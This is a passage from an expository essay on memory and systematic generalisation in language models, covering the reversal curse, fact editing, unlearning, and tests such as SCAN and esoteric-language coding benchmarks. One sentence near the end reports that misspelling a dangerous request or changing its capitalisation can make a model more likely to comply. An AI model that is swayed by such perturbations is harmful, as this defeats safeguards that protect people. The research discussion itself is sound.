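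Reasoning can also supply a false fact. Final answers were right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Part of this gap probably arises because hard questions cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a smaller gap when they compared attempts at the same question. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not by default reason in the way that best helps recall, but reinforcement learning can improve this.

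### From B back to A

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, for example that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. The training set stated each fact in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The largest model then supplied the right name for 96.7% of descriptions, but the right description for only 0.1% of names. Facts stated with the name first were just as hard to reverse, and the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. Varying the wording therefore did not enable the model to reverse the facts when the order stayed the same.

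Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that training a model to predict the next word trains it only to go from earlier words to later ones. In the matrix memory of the first section, one can go from answer to cue by transposing the matrix, but a transformer has no such operation. To get from Hawthorne to *Abyssal Melodies*, it needs weights that take Hawthorne as their input. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, prove that when a simple one-layer transformer is trained on one direction, its weights for the other direction give every candidate the same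 score.

Ma and colleagues found that a small addition to the data can change this. Besides the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, they included sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which do not state who Bob's wife is. A model with a billion parameters then answered about half of the reverse questions, up from almost none.

A simplified two-by-two matrix shows why this can work. Its columns stand for the cues Alice and Bob, and its rows for the answers Alice and Bob. The original fact puts a 1 in Alice's column and Bob's row. Sentences that link each person to themselves put 1s on the diagonal. The data don't determine the last entry, which links the cue Bob to the answer Alice. Training tends towards matrices with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when columns repeat one another. The norm is 2.24 if the last entry is 0 and 2 if it is 1, so training favours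 filling in the reverse link.

The effect is fragile in real language models. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers, but only 10% when they were three-token names. The simpler sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help.

### Reversal as a binding problem

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose an explanation that also centers on names. They trained transformers on facts in both directions for one group of entities and in only one direction for another, then tested the missing direction. When each entity had its own vector, the models' mean reciprocal rank was between 0.81 and 0.975, on a scale where 1 means the right answer always comes first and 0.5 means it always comes second. When each entity instead had a two-token name that the model had to predict token by token, accuracy was 0.0%.

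One of the two causes Wang and Sun suggest is a mismatch between two representations of the same person. When Tom Smith is the subject of a sentence, the model's lower layers build a representation of him from his name, but when he is the answer, one forms in the upper layers, just before the model outputs his name. Nothing in ordinary training makes these representations match, so what the model learns about Smith as a subject may not be available when he is the answer.

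The other cause is interference between similar names. If two names activate some of the same neurons, a training step that corrects one person's vector also changes the other's, in proportion to the dot product of the two names' activations. Overlapping cues mix up answers in a matrix memory in the same way.

To test the first cause, Wang and Sun had a model predict an entity's representation instead of its name. The model learned to reverse facts, but it did worse with more layers or when more people shared a first or last name. Adding a memory layer that in effect gave each name its own entry removed much of this interference, but it did not help a model that still predicted names token by token. The mismatch between representations therefore seems to be the main obstacle. Shared storage cannot be the main obstacle, because the models with one vector per entity also kept their facts in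 shared weights and could reverse them.

Changing the training objective can also make reversal possible. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama's, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training in which a model fills in hidden words. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, two versions of this method raised reversal accuracy from near zero to 86.4% and 45.0%. Accuracy fell to 0% when the hidden words never included the answer to the reverse question.

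Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a linear classifier could not distinguish the difference between them from the differences between the states for certain other facts. The models therefore seem to store a fact and its reverse as separate entries, though the two could still be linked in a more complicated way.

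A database can also have a separate index for each direction, but both indexes point to the same record, so correcting the record corrects both answers. Language models lack this link between the two directions. Wang and Sun cite a finding that editing a fact in one direction does not update it in the other.

Newer models do much better with real facts. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 without reasoning recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. This is weak evidence that training now teaches models to reverse facts, because well-known facts often appear online in both orders.

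Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list of answers. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. The test does not establish this, because if Oasis is one of the options, a model can use the forward association from Oasis to the Boardwalk club.

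### The same fact in a prompt

Berglund and colleagues noticed that models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) directly compares reversing facts in the prompt with reversing facts learned through fine-tuning, using Gemini 1.5 Flash. When all the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities were in the prompt, the model reversed nearly all of those it was tested on. When it was fine-tuned on the same facts instead, it scored near zero. This was worse than guessing because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training.

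The difference was smaller for made-up comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning alone also produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure where other facts could support the same conclusion. For instance, learning that eagles have wings gives a model another way to connect eagles with birds.

The model can therefore reverse the fact, so its failure to do so after fine-tuning must come from how the weights learned the fact or how they store it. In a prompt, every token keeps its own key and value, so when a question mentions *Abyssal Melodies*, the model can match those words to the prompt and retrieve the name beside them. Training instead adjusts shared weights to make later words more likely after earlier ones, and doesn't keep the sentence itself.

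This difference probably depends more on what information is kept than on shared storage, since Wang and Sun's models could reverse facts in shared weights. A prompt keeps the whole sentence, including information that no question has yet required, whereas training keeps mainly what helped with prediction. *Latent learning* (2025) similarly suggests that a memory for past episodes could complement learning in weights by letting a system reuse an experience for a purpose that was irrelevant when it happened.

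### Are these just gaps in training?

These results can be read as evidence of poor training data rather than a limit of neural memory. Five varied biographies were enough to make almost every fact retrievable in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences, and fine-tuning on these worked as well as putting the original sentences in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and this also greatly improved the models' ability to reverse facts.

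This reading is mostly right for retrieval and reversal. Its main weakness is that someone has to provide for each kind of access in advance. Golovneva and colleagues note that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of tokens of training text, because most facts occur rarely. Obscure facts are therefore the least likely to appear in several forms, and Calderon and colleagues' models also had the most trouble recalling them. Rewriting the data can help, but it gives the model more ways to retrieve a fact without making them all draw on a single record.

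Reasoning allows more flexible access to stored facts because it writes them out as text, creating a temporary symbolic record. To identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list actors, recall that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, and then reverse that sentence as easily as any other in its prompt. This works only if Tom Cruise is among the actors it lists.

### Changing one fact

According to *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), a successful edit must make the model give the new answer, including for other wordings of the question, without changing unrelated behaviour. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. To change a model's answer to who is president of the United States, the method takes the neurons' activations at the end of "United States" as the cue and finds an output that would make the model name the new president.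 It then changes the matrix of outgoing weights so that the cue produces that output.

In the first section, such a correction stored the difference between the right answer and the current one under the new cue, which spoiled an older answer. Storing the difference under another vector can avoid this. The old cue was (1, 0), the new cue was (0.6, 0.8) and the difference was (−0.6, 1). The vector (0, 1.25) has a dot product of 1 with the new cue and 0 with the old one, so storing the difference under it corrects the new answer without changing the old one. The resulting matrix has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25).

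This works exactly only if the old cues leave a direction free. Otherwise, an editor has to compromise. If W is the current matrix, Liu and colleagues choose the change Δ that minimises

λ₁‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

The first term measures the error between the outputs for the new cues K and their answers V, and the second measures changes to the outputs V₀ for the old cues K₀. The two λs determine how much each term matters. The calculation requires a matrix that summarises the old cues, but not a list of the old facts.

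In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 10,000 edits made together remained effective. When the edits were made one after another, two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000, and the model also lost general language ability. Liu and colleagues attribute this to changes that build up in the weights because each update doesn't account enough for earlier ones. They derive a step-by-step update that gives the same matrix as making all the edits together, apart from rounding errors. The update rules therefore caused the collapse, and it doesn't show that shared weights cannot take thousands of changes. *HiEdit* (2026) reports a method that selects different layers for different facts and still worked after 20,000 edits.

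Standard tests can miss the damage that editing does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad, without costing it accuracy* (2026) tested five combinations of model and editing method. After 1,000 edits, three of them scored no better than chance on the MMLU exam questions, even though every edit counted as successful.

An edit's side effects on other facts are easier to attribute to shared storage. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, measured the overlap between a model's internal states for pairs of facts, then edited one fact in each pair and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. Greater overlap went with greater change, with rank correlations between about 0.70 and 0.92 across three models and five editing methods. The facts need not be related in meaning, so an edit about politics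 could affect an answer about music. This pattern is what the arithmetic of superposition predicts, although Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effects, which probably raised the correlations.

Storing edits more separately from the rest of the model seems to limit the damage. When Cai and colleagues changed only Engram's lookup tables, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks after 5,000 edits.

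Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If a model is edited to give Alice a new husband, its answer about that man's wife should change too. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 33% and 50% for two models on the logical consequences of successful edits, but these come from only nine and eight edited facts. A simple database would do no better. It stores facts separately, which makes it easy to change one without affecting the others, but also leaves related facts out of date unless somebody has written a rule to update them.

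### Removing a fact

Removing a fact from a matrix memory requires the exact vectors for its cue and answer. After ordinary training, nobody has such a pair to subtract, because each text changed many weights slightly and later texts changed them again. Retraining the model without the text removes its influence exactly, but *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that this often takes too many resources to do for each removal request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model to make it behave as if it had never been trained on the text.

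*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows why a model's behaviour is not a sufficient test of whether content has been removed. Training an unlearned model further on separate, harmless data tends to bring the forgotten content back. A model retrained without the original content should not recover it this way, because it would have nothing to restore. The recovery suggests that unlearning left some of the content in the weights and mainly made it harder to reach. This is difficult to avoid because erasing every trace of one fact could mean changing weights that also store many others.

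### Recognising that there is no record

The entropic table can reject a cue outright, but language models rarely do. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) studied the Bielik family of models, whose 2,520 answers included "I don't know" only twice. Yet their activations separated familiar from unfamiliar entities almost perfectly for every model size and subject tested. The models therefore contained the information needed to reject an unknown name, but it rarely affected their answers.

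*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist and finds that they respond much as they do to rare real ones. It cites research that links invented answers to training that encourages models to answer even when uncertain. The failure to reject unknown names thus seems to come more from training than from storage.

Recognising a name is not enough to tell whether a particular fact about that person is missing. A database that holds Ann's address but not her phone number can show that the phone field is empty. Nothing in a model's shared weights corresponds to an empty field, so a model that recognises Ann's name may produce a phone number even if it never stored one.

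## Do neural networks generalise systematically?

A language model that cannot say what Uriah Hawthorne composed has failed to retrieve a fact, but it may still understand sentences about him. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerns understanding. Researchers check whether a network's understanding is systematic by training it on some combinations of words and testing it on others.

The difficulty of such a test depends on which combinations researchers hold back from training. Vegner and colleagues use a scale that Hadley proposed in 1994. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word is in a position it also occupied during training. Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences tested for weak systematicity. A strongly systematic network can also handle words in positions that are new for them, including inside embedded clauses. People seem to do this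 easily. For example, someone who has heard the word "dax" only in "I saw a dax" can understand "the dax saw me".

### Jumping twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained recurrent networks to translate simple commands into actions. The command "jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times over. Their data set, SCAN, contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar can form from 13 words. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave a score of about 93%.

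The networks did much worse when "jump" occurred only by itself in training, while "run", "walk" and "look" occurred in every kind of command. A network that generalised systematically would be able to carry out "jump twice" after learning "jump" and "run twice". The best of 180 network designs got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. Adding eight longer commands with "jump" to the training set raised this to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. The networks could therefore generalise to a new verb, but only after training on many examples of its use.

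The networks did much better in the same experiment with "turn left", getting about 90% correct, probably because commands such as "walk left" had already shown them when to turn left. But the mistakes were strange. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". This is close to the punctate mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn said does not exist.

Good scores on SCAN do not settle the question either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that simple models can do well on tasks with a new verb, even without access to their own previous outputs. Vegner and colleagues cite this as evidence that a network can succeed on SCAN without being systematic.

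### Practising on thousands of small languages

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) kept a standard transformer but changed its training, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Each training episode uses a small invented language in which four nonsense words name colours and three others stand for operations, such as repeating the preceding colour three times. A program generates up to 14 study examples, which pair strings of these words with rows of coloured circles, and up to 10 queries, which are strings without the circles.

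The network receives a query and all the study examples as one input, and has to produce the right circles. If the examples show that "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "dax fep" is three red circles, then "wif fep" should be three green ones. In the next episode the words mean something else, so memorising that "dax" is red does not help. After 100,000 episodes, Lake and Baroni fixed the weights and tested the network on a new language. Anything it learned about that language had to come from the examples in its input, much as a language model can pick up a new word from a prompt.

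They gave the same language to 25 people, who had no special training:

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers on outputs longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in the first row is less impressive than it looks because Lake and Baroni included human-like errors in the training answers, at about the rate people had made them, and then sampled the network's responses from its output probabilities. When the network instead gave its most probable answer, the best training run was right every time. A standard transformer's ability to learn a new language of this kind from 14 examples is better evidence of systematic generalisation.

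A variant of the method also reduced the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%, but it failed every SCAN command that required a longer sequence of actions than those in training. On COGS, a test in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, it handled new words well but failed every example of three kinds of new sentence structure. Lake and Baroni count these failures as a problem of productivity, which they consider largely distinct from systematicity, and conclude that they have successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

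### Rules just outside the training range

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*. They tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained without human-like errors and reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the language and study examples from the human experiment, generated 100 new queries, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 queries, always wrong on 25, and sometimes right on the other 24.

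One query the network got wrong has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", with colour names here replacing the nonsense words. "Surround" puts red on both sides of blue, "thrice" gives three blues, and "after" moves the phrase that follows it to the front, so the answer is blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The study examples had shown the word for blue only by itself. The network gave the correct answer for 46% of the assignments. For another 24%, its answer fitted a different way of grouping the words. When Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the study examples, as Lake had suggested to them, the share of correct answers rose to 64%.

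Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the network succeeds on a nearly identical query, "blue surround blue after blue thrice". They compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not the same sentence with the names changed. The comparison is somewhat unfair. The answer to the easier query is six blue circles however one groups or orders the parts, so the network could get it right without having learned what "after" does.

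The other results are harder to explain away. With the study examples in their original order, accuracy on the difficult query was 62% when green was the colour shown only by itself, but 16% when yellow was. A systematic learner's accuracy should not depend on which colour is shown alone.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the meaning of the word for "thrice" so that it repeated a colour some other number of times. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn any number of repetitions in that range, though less reliably towards eight, but it could not learn one or nine. Outside the range, it failed even when the study examples contained the answer to the query. They then trained new networks without any operations that produced four circles, and these could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. The failure at four clearly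 shows that the networks had not learned the general rule, whereas the failure at nine might only reflect a lack of practice with such long outputs.

They did not give these new tests to people, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. People got about a fifth of Lake and Baroni's original queries wrong, so they might also fail some of the harder ones. It seems much less likely that people would learn to repeat a colour three times and five times but not four.

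Lake and Baroni do not appear to have published a reply. They had already conceded in their 2023 paper that the method does not automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network has not practised or to concepts outside the range of the training episodes. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the network's abilities meet the challenge than about what those abilities are.

### Two verdicts on the field

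Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, also retested Lake and Baroni's network. They found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used combinations of operations that had also occurred in training, though with words and colours assigned differently. The network might therefore have memorised these combinations and only had to work out the new labels. When they ran each query ten times, the network scored 41%, 52% and 54% on its three worst languages. In the worst, it often confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only study example with "twice" also contained "thrice", but other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear.

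These are the worst of 200 results, so they show that the network is unreliable rather than how it usually performs. Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities, but their evidence comes from one network with 1.4 million parameters. They blame its failures on having to answer in one go, without checking a guessed rule against the examples. They see progress on this in language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason step by step, so their diagnosis may not apply to the models that matter most now.

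Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, judge neural networks more favourably. They still see a gap between networks and people, but consider it "smaller than ever before". One reason they give is that language models can combine ideas that probably never occurred together in training, for example by writing a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. They also cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences.

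People are also less rule-bound than classicists supposed. Both people and language models judge the logic of an argument less accurately when their knowledge of the world interferes. Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic systems describe the problems a mind has to solve, while networks describe how it approximately solves them, which is close to Smolensky's position in 1988. Griffiths and colleagues admit that language models can still be erratic, and that misspelling a dangerous request or changing its capitalisation can make a model more likely to comply.

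The two reviews apply different standards. Woydt and colleagues want a system that consistently avoids erratic errors, which people may not manage either. Griffiths and colleagues want one that does about as well as people on the same tasks. The second standard is more reasonable for a theory of human thought, but applying it requires testing people too, and hardly anyone has done so on the cases where networks fail most oddly.

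### What a test score can show

Vegner and colleagues argue that even a perfect score would not show that a network's representations are systematic, because there may be another way to pass the test. In their example, psychologists used a matching task to find out whether animals understand "same" and "different", but some animals solved it by responding to how varied the items were. The accuracy of a transformer trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan was similarly misleading. The model predicted the next turn very well, but the map implied by its predictions contained impossible roads, and it often failed when researchers forced it to take a detour.

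A model's failure on a test can also be misleading. A revised version of COGS changed how the logical formulas were written but not what they meant, and the same kinds of model did much better on new sentence structures. They had evidently failed the original version partly because of its notation. Vegner and colleagues therefore want researchers to examine a network's internal states as well as its answers, as McCoy and colleagues did with GPT-OSS.

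Another suggested test is to measure how much more data a network needs as its vocabulary grows. Going from 10 names to 20 raises the number of "X loves Y" sentences from 100 to 400. A learner that treated every sentence separately would need about four times as many examples, but a systematic learner would need only about twice as many.

Existing tests may also be too easy in one respect. A command like "jump twice" states which actions to perform, whereas most real problems require working that out. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, showed transformers two grids of digits and asked for a sequence of moves, such as shifting a row or rotating a block, that would turn the first into the second. Their largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new grids. It solved 55.3% of grids designed so that moves would partly cancel or hide one another, and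 15.8% of those with the longest sequences. The gap remained for sequences no longer than those in training, but largely disappeared when the moves interfered less or when the researchers supplied all but the last move. These networks had at most 88 million parameters and were trained only on this task, so the results are better evidence about the tests than about current language models.

### Current models in unfamiliar languages

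Large language models are difficult to test for strong systematicity because outsiders rarely know which combinations their training data contained. One solution is to choose tasks on which familiar patterns would lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages with unusual rules to GPT-4o and several open models, without examples. The models' answers generally moved in the direction the rules required, and a few translations were exactly right. Performance varied a lot, but the study shows that even these older models could sometimes follow a new rule that conflicted with the patterns of ordinary text.

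Programming is a stricter test because a program either works or doesn't. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, gave leading models 80 short problems to solve in very rare programming languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the rare languages, even with full documentation and up to five attempts with error messages. The models knew how to solve the problems and had the rules of each language, but they seem to have failed to combine the two.

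A few months later, a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), let models edit files and run their programs any number of times before submitting them. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8% of the Brainfuck problems, up from at most 6.2% in the earlier study. Across four rare languages, it averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%.

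In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 succeeded mainly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code. A Python function can name an operation, such as printing a number, so the model can reuse it without tracking every position on the tape. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this method, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Weaker models did not find the method themselves, and a written description of it hardly helped them, but a library of ready-made helper functions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved problems to 64.

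Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, turned a similar idea into a training method. A harness is the software around a language model that determines what the model sees and what happens to its output. Their harness keeps a long text outside the model, and the model writes code to split the text up and send the pieces to fresh copies of itself. For example, to count how many of 10,000 questions ask about a place, the model can have the copies label a few questions at a time and then add up the results in code. Each copy gets a short, familiar task, though the whole task may be far longer than any in training.

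Zhang and colleagues trained this system only on short tasks, and it did nearly as well on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The same language model without the harness often did better on the short tasks but improved much less on the long ones. What the system learned also carried over to new subjects, for instance from classifying questions to detecting spam.

In both studies, some of the systematicity comes from symbols outside the network. A loop in a program treats the ten-thousandth item exactly like the first, and a Classicist could fairly say that Fodor and Pylyshyn had this kind of structure-sensitive process in mind. But the network writes the program, and it could not reliably write a suitable one for each new problem if its abilities were all unrelated.

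The same applies to the open conjectures that language models have proved and the large programs they now write. A long proof combines familiar steps in a new order, so these successes are strong evidence of systematic behaviour across a wide range of problems. They are weaker evidence about any single step, because the systems can write out their reasoning, check it and try again. Zhang and colleagues still describe language models as unreliable at combining familiar skills, though they grant that the models can solve superhuman tasks. It would be odd to hold the external aids against the models, because mathematicians use paper too, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves appealed to what people can do with a pencil when arguing that human competence is unlimited.

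### Does training explain systematicity?

Systematic behaviour does not by itself explain why all minds are systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences. A list may well be the most efficient way to store it, but a list does not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and not three.

Aizawa objected that a Classical grammar can leave out a sentence too. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that leaving one out requires extra rules, so symbolic systems are systematic by default. This is a good reply if something makes minds prefer simpler grammars. But then that preference is part of the explanation for systematicity, and a connectionist may be able to appeal to a similar preference in how networks learn.

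Large language models may be systematic because a network that has to predict trillions of words cannot store every sentence separately, so training favours parts that it can reuse. Systematicity would then be a likely result of the task and the network's limited size, rather than a coincidence. But the smaller experiments show that this explanation is incomplete. Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks learned nearly all their SCAN training commands without learning to "jump twice", and Goodale and Mascarenhas's networks learned to repeat a colour three and five times but not four. To explain systematicity, a theory of learning would have to predict which kinds of training produce it and where it will fail. Current theories do not seem able to do this, so for now the success of language models is evidence of systematicity but does little to explain it.

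An explanation based on vast amounts of text would also be hard to apply to people. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a human learner encounters roughly 10 million to 100 million words, and report that language models trained on that much text are far less impressive. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may also become more systematic through practice, since they get better at learning words as they grow up and need years of schooling to master mathematics and logic. But they concede that children do not practise on thousands of related artificial grammars, and that the adults in their experiment managed without such practice.
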